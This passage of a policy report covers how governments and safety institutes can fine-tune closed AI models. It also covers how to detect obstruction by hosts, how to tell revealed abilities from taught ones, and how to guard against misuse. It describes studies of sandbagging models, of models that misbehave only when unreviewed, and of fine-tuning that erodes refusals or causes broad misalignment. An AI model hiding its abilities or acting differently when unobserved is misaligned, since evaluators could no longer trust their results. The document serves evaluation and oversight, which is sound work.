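Adapters are also limited in how much training data they suit. *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, from the University of Virginia, gives the rule of thumb that an adapter should have at least as many weights as there are tokens in the training answers. By that rule, the adapter in the table would suit up to 262 million tokens. The tax authority's 5,000 example replies come to 2.5 million tokens at most, so a much smaller adapter would do. But AI Singapore trained its Qwen-based model on about 100 billion tokens of regional text, nearly 400 times the table adapter's limit. A ministry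 with a project of that size should expect to train all the model's weights, and in practice it would need a copy of them to do so.

### Five settings compared

| Setting | Who sees the training data | Who sees the weights | Who sees the gradients | Who sees the results | Who can stop the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Public body and host | Host | Host | Public body and host | Either |
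| Training-loop interface | Public body and host | Host; the public body may get its adapter | Host | Public body and host | Either |
| Developer's premises | Usually both | Developer, and visitors if it agrees | Developer, and visitors if it agrees | Both; the developer may limit what leaves | Either, but the developer controls the building |
| Enclave | In principle, only the public body | In principle, only the developer | In principle, nobody | Whoever the two sides agreed on | Whoever operates the machine |
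| Government copy | Public body | Public body and developer | Public body | Public body | Public body |

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight being trained. Each number measures how a small change to that weight would affect the model's error. The training loop is the program that controls when the computer calculates gradients and when it uses them to update the weights.

#### A managed service

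On a managed service, the public body uploads a file of examples and chooses a few settings. *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the body has no control of the training loop. Managed services have the longest commercial record with large closed models, including versions of GPT and Gemini, and a small job can cost less than a hundred dollars.

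A safety institute needs to know how the host trains the model, even if a ministry that just wants better letters may not. If a tuned model still fails a hacking test, the institute has to work out whether the model lacks the ability or the service trained it badly. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) recommends that developers offer trusted researchers a "research API", an interface that would include fine-tuning and disclose how the training works. The recommendation is based on a literature review and on interviews with AI researchers, some of whom had dropped projects because they couldn't get enough access to suitable models.

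#### An interface for the training loop

Tinker, a service from the American company Thinking Machines, gives the outsider much more control. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the service's documentation, the customer writes the training loop and runs it on an ordinary computer without specialised chips. For the tax authority, one cycle would go like this:

1. The authority's program sends a batch of example letters to Tinker, with the formula for measuring the model's error.
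2. Tinker runs the model on the letters and calculates the gradients.
3. When the program asks for it, Tinker uses the gradients to update the adapter.
4. The program asks the tuned model for a few sample replies, checks them, and decides whether to continue, change the settings or save the adapter.

Choosing the formula matters because the outsider can then tell the model what to preserve as well as what to learn. For example, the authority could have the training minimise

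$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{letters}} + \lambda D$$

where the first term is the error on the letters, *D* measures how far the model's answers to ordinary questions have drifted from the original answers, and *λ* sets how much the drift counts. Charnock and colleagues reserve this freedom for white-box access, but Tinker shows that a host can grant it without letting anyone read the weights.

Fine-tuning through a company's service also works for very large models. In December 2025, Thinking Machines began letting any customer of its Tinker service fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. By October 2026, the service offered models with between 4 billion and a trillion weights, according to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026). Tinker trains only adapters, but the company says they perform as well as full fine-tuning for many purposes, especially reinforcement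 learning.

Most of these models are open-weight, so a public body could have downloaded them anyway. A more useful precedent came on November 5, when Thinking Machines released a model with 594 billion weights, 17 billion of them active for any one token. It planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety tests. Until then, customers could fine-tune the model on Tinker but couldn't download the adapters they trained, according to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Outsiders therefore trained a large model whose weights were closed, while the host kept both the model and the adapters. This shows that the engineering works. But Thinking Machines was both developer and host, and it wanted customers to fine-tune the model, so the example is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer objected.

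An ordinary Tinker account is also risky for a public body because, under Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026), the company may slow down, suspend or end a customer's access without notice, and may withdraw any model. If the contract ends for a reason other than the customer's breach, the company will try to keep the customer's files available for 30 days. A separate enterprise agreement overrides these terms, and a public body should ask for one.

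#### The developer's premises

Government staff could instead work at the developer's offices, on its machines and with its training software. Developers' employees already fine-tune the largest models this way, as OpenAI's staff did when they made dangerous copies of gpt-oss. There seems to be no public case of government staff doing the same with a closed model.

Visitors working on site at the developer can ask questions and watch the training, which helps when something breaks. But the developer can also watch them, and it may decide what they can take away. The six days that outside researchers spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in would be too short for most training projects. An institute would want its own locked workspace, several weeks on site, and a written right to leave with its measurements.

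#### An enclave

An enclave is a protected part of a computer's hardware that keeps data encrypted except while the chip is working on it. Even the machine's owner should not be able to read what is inside. Before sending anything in, each side can get a signed statement from the chip showing exactly which program it is running, a step called attestation. The developer would then send in its encrypted weights, the institute would send in its encrypted training data, and the enclave would release only the outputs that both had approved in advance.

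Fine-tuning a model inside an enclave would solve several problems at once, but nobody appears to have shown that it works. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a 2024 proof of concept that used enclaves to evaluate a model privately. The proof of concept could only run benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Fine-tuning is harder because it has to update and store weights as it runs, and a large model would need many protected chips that exchange data securely. A public body could reasonably fund a trial on an open-weight model, but it shouldn't rely on an enclave for an evaluation that is due soon.

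#### A government copy

A public body that has its own copy of the weights can train the model however it likes, in private, for as long as its licence or legal power allows. Open-weight models have made this routine, as the Taiwanese and Singaporean projects show. If the body rents its servers, the cloud company could still stop the training.

The closest public example for closed models is OpenAI's agreement to install a reasoning model at Los Alamos, which was for using the model rather than training it. The hardware is also very expensive. At 2 bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which fills 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each before any training starts.

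For a test copy of a closed model, a training-loop interface is the most practical setting today. It gives an institute the control it needs and requires less from the developer than handing over the weights. There are more options for a government-use version, and a managed service will often be enough. If the training data is classified, though, the public body should keep both the data and the model in a government facility, even if that means settling for an open-weight model.

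### A legal right still needs the host's engineers

Even if a court upholds an order that lets a safety institute fine-tune a closed model, the institute can't begin until the host loads the right version onto enough chips and connects it to training software. The system that answers customers' questions usually can't train the model, because it isn't built to calculate gradients and may hold the weights in a compressed format that suits quick replies better than training. A host that has never sold fine-tuning for that model may have to build the interface from scratch or adapt the developer's internal tools.

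Engineers also have to keep the job running. Large training runs use many chips, and one faulty chip can halt the whole run. Tinker's customers don't notice most failures because Thinking Machines' staff have spent a year automating the repairs. An institute working with a reluctant host under a court order would have no such staff to help it.

Holding the weights removes most of this dependence, but to run the model the institute would also need the code that describes how the matrices fit together and the vocabulary that turns text into tokens. Open-weight developers normally publish both, while a closed developer would have to supply them. An order or contract should therefore cover these files as well as the weights, name an engineer who will answer questions within a day, and start the evaluation period only after a small trial job has succeeded.

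### How an unwilling host could spoil the job

A host that dislikes the project can comply badly instead of refusing openly, and some ways of doing this look like ordinary technical trouble.

#### A different version

The host could supply a weaker or safer version of the model than the one the public uses. Bucknall and colleagues compare this risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars used the position of the steering wheel and other clues to recognise an emissions test and then ran more cleanly. A developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and controls the model throughout.

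Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an identifier that reveals nothing about its design. The developer could also publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file of weights that changes if even one weight changes. Neither proves which file the host has loaded. For now, an institute can put the same few hundred questions to the public service and to the untuned model in its training interface, and compare the probabilities each assigns to the next token. Small differences are normal because different chips round numbers differently, but large ones need an explanation. The comparison would miss a version that differs only on a narrow subject, so the questions should include the subject under investigation. In the longer term, attestation by an enclave could prove which file is running.

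The model version must also stay the same. If the host updates the model halfway through, the institute can't tell whether its own training caused a change in the scores. It should repeat some of its comparison questions every day.

#### Throttling

Slow service can ruin an evaluation that has a deadline. Suppose an institute wants to train on 2.5 million tokens, three times over, with each of 20 settings. That makes 150 million tokens, or 625,000 an hour if the training runs continuously for ten days. If the host cuts the speed to a tenth of that, the institute will have tried only two settings by the deadline, and may report that training revealed nothing.

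A public body can check the speed by working out the minimum it needs beforehand, writing that into the contract or order, and recording the time of every request and reply. The deadline should be extended automatically whenever the speed falls below the minimum.

#### Hidden filters

The host could silently filter out training examples it considers dangerous. To check, the institute can measure the probability the model assigns to each training answer before and after training. Training on an answer should raise its probability. If the probability rises for answers about cookery but not for those about network attacks, the examples about network attacks may never have reached the model.

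An output filter could replace the tuned model's answers with refusals. To help detect this, the institute can train the model to begin every answer with the same made-up word. A refusal that begins with that word probably came from the model, while one without it may have come from a filter. This check could miss a filter that only weakens answers, or a host that recognises the word and copies it.

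#### Poor training

The host could also accept all the data but train on it with updates too small to have much effect. A standard test for a broken training system is to train a model repeatedly on about ten examples with short answers and see whether it can reproduce the answers word for word. If a large model can't, it has not trained properly. The institute can also run the same job on an open-weight model twice, once on its own machines and once through the host's interface. If the results differ widely, the interface is probably at fault.

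A training-loop interface makes all these checks much easier than a managed service, because the institute sees the model's error at every step instead of receiving a finished product. The institute should also save its adapter at the end of each day, preferably outside the host's systems. If the host then suddenly suspended access, the institute would lose up to a day's work, provided the host later restored access to the same base model.

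### Protecting the developer's weights

Developers reasonably object that outsiders with deep access might steal a model, damage it or let somebody else in. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. It draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, including people from leading AI companies. Three of its ratings matter most for fine-tuning.

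| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Access that continues after it should have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights and other internals | High | Not rated | Not rated |
| Changing the weights, including by fine-tuning | Medium | High | High |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the power to change a model is the riskiest kind of access overall, and they describe access to the underlying computers as the "hardest to detect and revoke". Their ratings are expert judgements, which they call indicative. Google supported the project, which does not cover access by government regulators. Regulators may have more secure buildings than a small research group, but they are also attractive targets for foreign spies.

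The findings weaken the case for fine-tuning less than they first appear to. Tampering is so serious because it affects everyone who later uses the altered model. A separate test copy has no later users, so the danger is that someone misuses or leaks it, which is a smaller problem than a corrupted public service. The ratings also support training through an interface, because the institute then doesn't need to log in to the host's servers or have access to read the weights, which has the highest rating for theft.

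Hurel and colleagues recommend controls that would suit this arrangement. The host can confine the training to an isolated environment that nothing can leave without approval. It can issue passwords that expire automatically, require physical security keys, and use a checklist on the last day to close every account. For a test copy, the checklist should also cover the adapter and any saved versions of it.

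A government copy of the weights is much harder to take back, because the developer has to trust the state laboratory's word that it has deleted them. Hurel and colleagues recall that when Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in 2023, the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. A public body should ask for a closed model's weights only if it can explain why an interface wouldn't be enough, for instance because its data is classified or the host has already obstructed it.

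Developers can also use security as an excuse to block evaluations. The first recommendation in RUSI's summary of the work is that security concerns should not impede evaluations critical to safety. A developer that rejects one setting as too risky should have to propose another that would still let the institute answer its question.

### Protecting the evaluator's data

The public body has secrets too. Bucknall and colleagues argue that most proposals for outside testing protect the developer and forget the evaluator. They define the difficulty with four sets of information. *P* is what a party wants to keep private and *R* is what it requires from the other, with *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator. There is a "mutual privacy problem" when

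$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing$$

An institute and a developer each need information the other wants to hide. The institute may need to know how the model's training works, which the developer treats as a trade secret. The developer wants proof that the institute is doing only what they agreed, and the easiest way to get it is to read the institute's files.

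If a model's developer can read the test questions, later evaluations could be spoiled, because the questions may end up in the next model's training data, deliberately or by accident. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and keep their fully private set away from commercial interfaces. Fine-tuning data reveals more than test questions do, because it also contains the correct answers. If the subject is hacking or biological weapons, those answers may themselves be dangerous.

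Developers' promises about customer data offer some protection. Some developers sell a "zero data retention" option, under which they don't store what customers send. Thinking Machines promises never to train on customers' content, but it keeps the right to inspect that content, including manually, to check that customers follow its rules. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify a promise not to log, and know of no cryptographic method that would prove the promise was kept. The European Commission has the power to have logging disabled, but someone would still have to verify that it was.

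Switching off every log would also conflict with Hurel and colleagues' advice that both sides log and review evaluation sessions. One compromise would be to log who connected, when, and how much they trained, but not the text they trained on. If the developer needs the text too, the host could encrypt the logged copy as it arrives, with a key that only a third party holds, and both sides could agree on which kinds of incident would justify decrypting it. This would limit casual reading but leave determined spying possible, because the host's machines would still handle the unencrypted text during training.

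Bucknall and colleagues also propose a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. A national laboratory might do this for a regulator. It could run the training on its own secure machines, then confirm to the regulator that the model was the right version and to the developer that nobody had copied the weights. This needs no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the laboratory.

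Secrecy limits how much the developer can help. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often understand their models best, but would rather have them share information with evaluators than see the evaluators' plans. For fine-tuning, the institute can partly solve this problem by consulting the developer both before and after the work. At the start, the developer can explain which training settings suit its model, without seeing any data. Once the institute has recorded its results, it can show the developer a few of its less sensitive examples and ask whether better training would have brought out more.

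## Running the training, checking the result and limiting its use

A tuned model's test score can overstate or understate what the original model could do. Training may teach the model the ability that the public body was trying to uncover, or damage the model so badly that it fails tasks it could do before. To rule out either mistake, the body has to plan its comparisons before training starts.

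### The procedure in order

Suppose a safety institute suspects that a model is better at finding security flaws in software than its scores suggest.

1. Fix the question. The institute writes down the ability it is testing, the tasks, the comparison model, the number of training runs and the score that would change its advice. Without this record, it could try twenty settings and report the one that confirmed its suspicion. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance. Two of them work at the EU's AI Office.

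2. Record the baseline. The institute runs the untuned model on the tasks several times, with the best prompts and tools it has. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists both among the ways to improve a finished model, so a baseline without them would exaggerate what the training added. The institute also runs its tests for side effects now, to have something to compare with later.

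3. Tune. The suspect model and the comparison model get the same data and settings. The institute repeats each run from several random starting points, because identical jobs can turn out differently.

4. Test on unseen tasks. In the UK institute's auditing game, one worked example of tic-tac-toe took most models, honest ones included, to nearly 100%. Taylor and colleagues explain that the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. The testers also kept whichever stage of training raised the evaluation score most. That favours lucky scores, so an institute should choose the stage on one set of tasks and report the score on another.

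5. Test for side effects. A tuned model that rambles or has forgotten basic skills may fail for that reason alone. When the testers in the auditing game trained models to stop refusing, scores on most other tasks fell significantly.

6. Store or delete. The institute deletes the test copy on a date it set at the start, and keeps the scores, settings and logs. A ministry that wants to use its version stores the exact file it tested.

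### Revealing an ability or teaching it

The following numbers are invented. The institute gives both models 100 unseen tasks before tuning and again afterwards. It knows that the comparison model lacks the skill.

| | Correct before tuning | Correct after tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Comparison model | 20 | 25 | 5 |

The comparison model's gain is an estimate of what the data can teach. The institute subtracts it from the suspect model's gain:

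$$D = (70 - 20) - (25 - 20) = 45$$

With only 100 tasks, luck affects each score. If the four scores vary independently, the standard error of *D*, in percentage points, is

$$100\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.75}{100}} \approx 8.5$$

The 95% range for the gap is 28 to 62 points, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so chance in the choice of tasks is a poor explanation for it. The range doesn't include differences between training runs, so the institute needs to repeat the runs.

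The result supports the view that the suspect model already had much of the skill and that training made the model use it. If the comparison model's score had risen to 65, the institute would have learned only that models learn the skill well from its data.

The result doesn't show that the model hid its ability on purpose, because it may have misread the answer format, or known the right techniques but rarely tried them. It also doesn't show that the model was hiding 45 points. In the auditing game, the password for the sandbagging model Oak raised its hacking score by 13 points, and training raised it by nearly three times as much. One honest model gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the testers continued to suspect it wrongly.

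How to interpret the result also depends on the comparison model. If the suspect model is a faster learner, it could gain more from the same data without having had the skill beforehand. The institute can check this by tuning both models on an unrelated skill that neither has. If the suspect model also improves far more on that skill, its 50 points are much weaker evidence that it already had the original one. Even a clean result is weak evidence about real attacks, which are longer and messier than test tasks.

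#### Looking for rare successes first

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) count training as revealing an ability if it makes behaviour more frequent that the model could already practically produce in a limited number of attempts. They count it as creating an ability if the model could not practically produce the behaviour before. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either, so knowing which method was used doesn't settle which has happened.

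They show why a large gain can come from an ability that was already there. Much reinforcement learning rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. Under that rule, the ideal tuned model satisfies

$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} + \frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta}$$

*p* is the probability of an answer before training and *q* the probability afterwards. *R* is the reward, and *β* sets how strongly the training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose the right answer, *a*, was a thousand times less likely than a common wrong one, *b*. The first term on the right is then about −6.9. If the right answer earns one more point of reward and *β* is 0.1, the second term is 10. The total is about 3.1, so the right answer becomes about 22 times as likely as the wrong one. The model's score would rise sharply, even though it could already produce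 the right answer before training.

An institute can look for such rare successes before training by having the model attempt each task many times. If a model solves a task in 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Repeated attempts are a useful test for writing a program that has to run, but not for multiple-choice questions, where guesses often succeed. They may also miss an ability that a model consistently conceals.

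#### Using the speed of learning as evidence

The same comparison can uncover hidden habits as well as hidden skills. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models on open examples of a bad behaviour but let the training change only a small random share of the adapter's weights, usually 3% to 25%. They expected a model that already had the behaviour to pick it up under this restriction, and other models to struggle. Their measure is

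$$R = \frac{e(p)}{e(1)}$$

where *e(p)* is how strongly the model shows the behaviour when training can change a fraction *p* of the weights, and *e(1)* is the same score when training can change them all.

They first built five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, did not mention obvious dangers in a user's plan. Restricted training distinguished these models from well-behaved controls, whereas ten kinds of trick prompt did not. The team then tried Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes falsely claims to have run computer code. When training could change 5% of the weights, *R* was 0.64 for this habit and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in the model.

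The share of weights trained matters a great deal, because the models learn nothing if it is too small, and the difference disappears if all the weights are trained. The auditor also needs examples of the suspected behaviour, and won't find out what triggers that behaviour. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or flags a model that has none. For now, a regulator could use a positive result to decide where to investigate further, but should not penalise a developer because of one.

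### How tuning can damage a model

#### Weaker refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on newer models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary datasets, producing 138 versions, and gave each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the versions, the share of requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

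The kind of training data strongly affected whether models kept refusing harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to rob a bank, but started to answer after training on 1,600 general examples of instructions and replies. It still refused after the same amount of training on school maths problems. Training on Alpaca, the set of general examples, weakened refusals in all 21 adapter-tuned versions of the seven main models. Training on maths problems or medical exam questions rarely did, although maths weakened one model's refusals considerably. A ministry's letters probably resemble the general examples more than the exam questions, so a letter-writing service deserves particular care.

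Training all of the weights did more damage than training an adapter. When the researchers repeated a job and changed only the random starting point, compliance typically differed by 5 points and once by 26. A ministry that retrains its model on the same data therefore can't rely on its old test results.

The tuned models could still recognise harmful requests. Cao and colleagues trained probes on the original models' internal activity and applied them unchanged to the tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probes still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. The separation shrank just before the answer began, especially in the models that had become most compliant. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise attributes the damage to the step that turns recognition into refusal, and argues that this is also why developers can repair it. A ministry could try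 adding examples of proper refusals to its training data, but would have to test the model again afterwards.

#### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it recommended violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code didn't show it, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026). It also largely disappeared when the training data presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

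That control suggests the apparent intent behind the examples matters. One explanation is that the model infers from bad examples what kind of author to imitate, then imitates that author everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with an experiment on a pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced rates of up to 45.4%.

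Fine-tuning can make large models misaligned too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B went from no misaligned answers to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Adjusting the tuned model's internal activity towards honesty reduced the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%, which would still be far too high for a public service.

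Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open-weight models, each trained on 13 datasets known to cause the problem. They measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on about 3,200 test items, and left out items on the subject of the training. They expressed each change as a share of the room for it to get worse:

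$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

For example, if a model deceived users in 20% of its answers before tuning and 60% afterwards, Δ would be 0.5. Average Δ over all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The low figure may partly reflect Qwen's unusual design, since the adapters left some of its components untouched.

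Twelve of the datasets had a matching control with the same questions but good answers. Models trained on the controls barely changed, so the damage came from the bad answers, not from fine-tuning itself. This should reassure a ministry with accurate training data. But an archive of old letters may contain careless or wrong advice, and an official should check it before anyone trains on it.

The study also shows that a short test can miss the damage. Many researchers test models with eight general questions from the original work. Models trained on one set of insecure code averaged zero on those questions, although their discrimination score had risen by 0.18 on the scale above. Models trained on one set of wrong maths answers also averaged zero, although their deception score had risen by 0.31.

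### Checks before a government-use version goes live

These results suggest four comparisons between the original model and the tuned one.

| Check | What to compare | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Several hundred harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound similar | Ordinary data can weaken refusals, and a repair can make the model refuse too much |
| Separate misbehaviours | Deception, discrimination, flattery and invented facts, each with its own test | One overall score can hide a change in a single behaviour |
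| General ability | Reasoning, following instructions and writing clearly | Lost ability can look like bad behaviour; Domingues and colleagues investigate any drop of more than 5 points |
| The job itself | Real cases from outside the training data, with results for different groups of people | A model can memorise examples, or serve some groups worse than others |

The ministry should test the whole service, including its search tool and filters, and should include prompts in the same format as the training data. Domingues and colleagues describe earlier work in which attempted repairs hid the misbehaviour, so models passed standard tests but still misbehaved in particular contexts.

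A model that passes *n* independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If it refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, for example, it could still answer up to about 1% of such requests in use. For a service that receives 2,000 harmful requests a year, that is about 20 harmful answers. The ministry therefore needs a way for staff and users to report bad answers, and an official who can switch the tuned version off the same day.

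Approval should also lapse when the model changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions end. A ministry should repeat the tests for each new adapter, base model or use.

### Who answers for harm

Suppose a ministry sends a widow a letter, generated by a tuned model, which wrongly states that she has no right to a pension, and she misses the deadline to claim. The ministry chose the training data, approved the model and put its name on the letter, so she should be able to seek a remedy from the ministry without having to find out which company trained which weights.

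Among the other organisations involved, responsibility depends on who caused the fault. The developer may be at fault if the original model makes the same mistake, the contractor if it trained on the wrong file, and the host if it loaded the wrong version. The ministry can often narrow down the cause by running the case through both the original and the tuned model, provided it kept both. Contracts can divide the cost among the organisations, but they should not reduce what the widow can claim. If a government forced a developer to remove a safeguard, it would be unfair to make the developer pay for harm that the safeguard would have prevented.

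The law on liability for tuned models appears unsettled, and in some countries the state is immune from certain claims. This report therefore proposes that a ministry name the responsible official before launch. Commentary in FedScoop similarly argues that, for both civilian and military systems, a human in the loop achieves little unless the institution has decided who may suspend the system and who answers for the consequences.

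### When the public body misuses the model

All of these checks assume that the public body means well. The methods work just as well for one that doesn't.

#### Political slant and censorship

*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that researchers who make models easier to align are also making them easier to censor. Since every kind of alignment suppresses some answers, the paper sets a test for misuse. Training counts as misuse under this test if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users.

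China is the most detailed example. Its internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing whether a model's answers are "safe", and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. This is ordinary safety training with different forbidden subjects. About half of the questions the model must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

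Democratic governments can slant models too. Ball and Hackemann also describe how the Trump administration pressed American companies to change their models, for instance by removing instructions about diversity. A ministry could introduce a slant less openly by tuning its chatbot on its own press releases. The chatbot might then defend the government's pension reform whenever somebody asked how to claim a pension, even if nobody had instructed it to.

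#### Surveillance

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that combines purchased data, camera footage and intelligence to look for possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It might catch many criminals, but a malicious government could also use the system to target opponents and ignore friends, and the defendants would find selective prosecution very hard to prove.

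O'Keefe's deeper worry is that a government could train a model never to refuse an order. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, and they have reason to, because they could be prosecuted for obeying it. Fine-tuning that removes a model's objections for a legitimate purpose could also remove one of the few safeguards that might stop an abuse.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examined surveillance, policing and military systems in six countries, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. It found that scattered systems can support authoritarian practices just as centralised ones can, and can escape oversight because they are scattered. Adapters could create the same oversight problem, although these findings do not show what tuned language models would do. Twenty agencies could each keep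 a small file that changes how a shared model treats people, and there might be no overseer with a list of those files.

#### A test that produces a tool

A test copy trained to break into computer networks is also a hacking tool that works outside tests. A government that could not lawfully order a developer to build such a tool might instead ask its safety institute to "evaluate" the model, then pass the trained copy to an intelligence agency.

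Even one such case would give developers good reason to resist every later request for training access, and foreign governments would stop trusting the institute's findings. A law that allows fine-tuning for evaluation should therefore forbid any other use of the copy, including by other parts of the same government.

### Public authority against a company's private rules

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon rejected the idea of leaving these decisions to developers, which some people favour because developers' usage policies already forbid many abuses. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act meant that the government does not recognise a company's right to set a usage policy that overrides the state's own view of what is lawful.

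One argument for that position is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, but the public does not elect a company's board. A company can also change its rules overnight or use them to serve its owner. Ball and Hackemann give the example of Elon Musk, who publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot. Grok's tone shifted soon afterwards. An analysis in Just Security criticises weak democratic control over the most capable models, and calls it ironic that a US government reluctant to regulate them now depends on a single company.

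The case against is that government decisions are often made by a few officials in a hurry. The Pentagon issued its threat as a 72-hour ultimatum rather than going through Congress or public rule-making, and the law firm Jones Walker describes the threat as probably the most expansive attempt at AI regulation in American history. In June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company had as little as 90 minutes to comply and that officials disclosed no specific threat. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. A White House official said the order was a last resort after hours of pleading with the company.

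Lawfulness is also a low standard when the law is old. If no statute forbids a new kind of surveillance, a company's refusal may be the only thing preventing it. But the public can't count on that refusal, because the company may give in, as Anthropic did on most of its restrictions, or lose the contract to a rival more willing to comply.

Public authorities have a better claim than companies, but only if someone outside the executive can refuse them. A minister who can order the training, approve it and judge the result has no more democratic legitimacy in practice than a company's chief executive. Companies should keep the right to challenge an order in court and to make their objections public. This would preserve some of the value of letting companies refuse, without giving them a veto over the law.

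### Safeguards against abuse

#### Purpose limits and prior approval

A purpose limit works only if it is specific, such as "one test copy of this model, for measuring its ability to find software flaws, until March 31". A limit such as "national security" would cover almost anything. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends end dates for emergency AI systems, along with independent boards that can revoke their authorisation. With an end date, officials who want to continue have to justify it, instead of other people having to argue that they should stop.

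O'Keefe proposes the most demanding kind of approval. Congress would ban AI by default in areas such as criminal investigation and domestic intelligence. The president would have to ask for an exception for each system, naming its users, purposes and safeguards, and the changes officials may make to it. Congress could, for instance, allow security updates but forbid adapting the system for a riskier use. Officials who deliberately broke the ban, and vendors who deliberately helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

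A list of permitted changes matters especially for fine-tuning, which can turn an approved model into a very different one in an afternoon. O'Keefe concedes the objection that Congress is gridlocked and short of technical staff, and suggests giving it its own research office. He also proposes approving testing and development in advance, so that agencies can bring Congress a finished proposal, but warns that the law must define testing carefully to stop agencies from using it to get around the ban.

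A vote in parliament would be far too slow for a single test copy. A judge could decide within days whether the institute has the legal power, but may not be able to tell whether training is necessary or prompting would be enough. A small technical panel could advise the judge on that. Its members would need security clearance because much of the work would be secret. Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* calls for review bodies with security clearance and the authority to check that contractual safeguards work in classified systems. The same bodies could inspect test copies.

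#### Separating testers from users

The people who make a dangerous test copy should not work for anyone who would like to use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence, and for waiting periods when people move between auditing and the AI industry. A safety institute could set similar waiting periods for moves between its testing team and an intelligence agency.

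Few governments have this separation. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to a ministry that also promotes technology. CAISI sits in the US Commerce Department, whose export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models in June. In both cases, a minister oversees the testers and also has an interest in what they find, though this doesn't prove abuse. A fixed term for the institute's director and a separate budget would help, as would technical barriers such as keeping the test copy on machines that no other agency can reach.

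#### Deletion and publication

Someone from outside the institute should witness the deletion of a test copy. Nobody can recheck a result once the model is gone, so the institute could keep the training data and settings under seal and repeat the work if a court asked. If the data is itself dangerous, an independent custodian should hold it. Even after the deletion, staff will still have what they learned about making the next copy.

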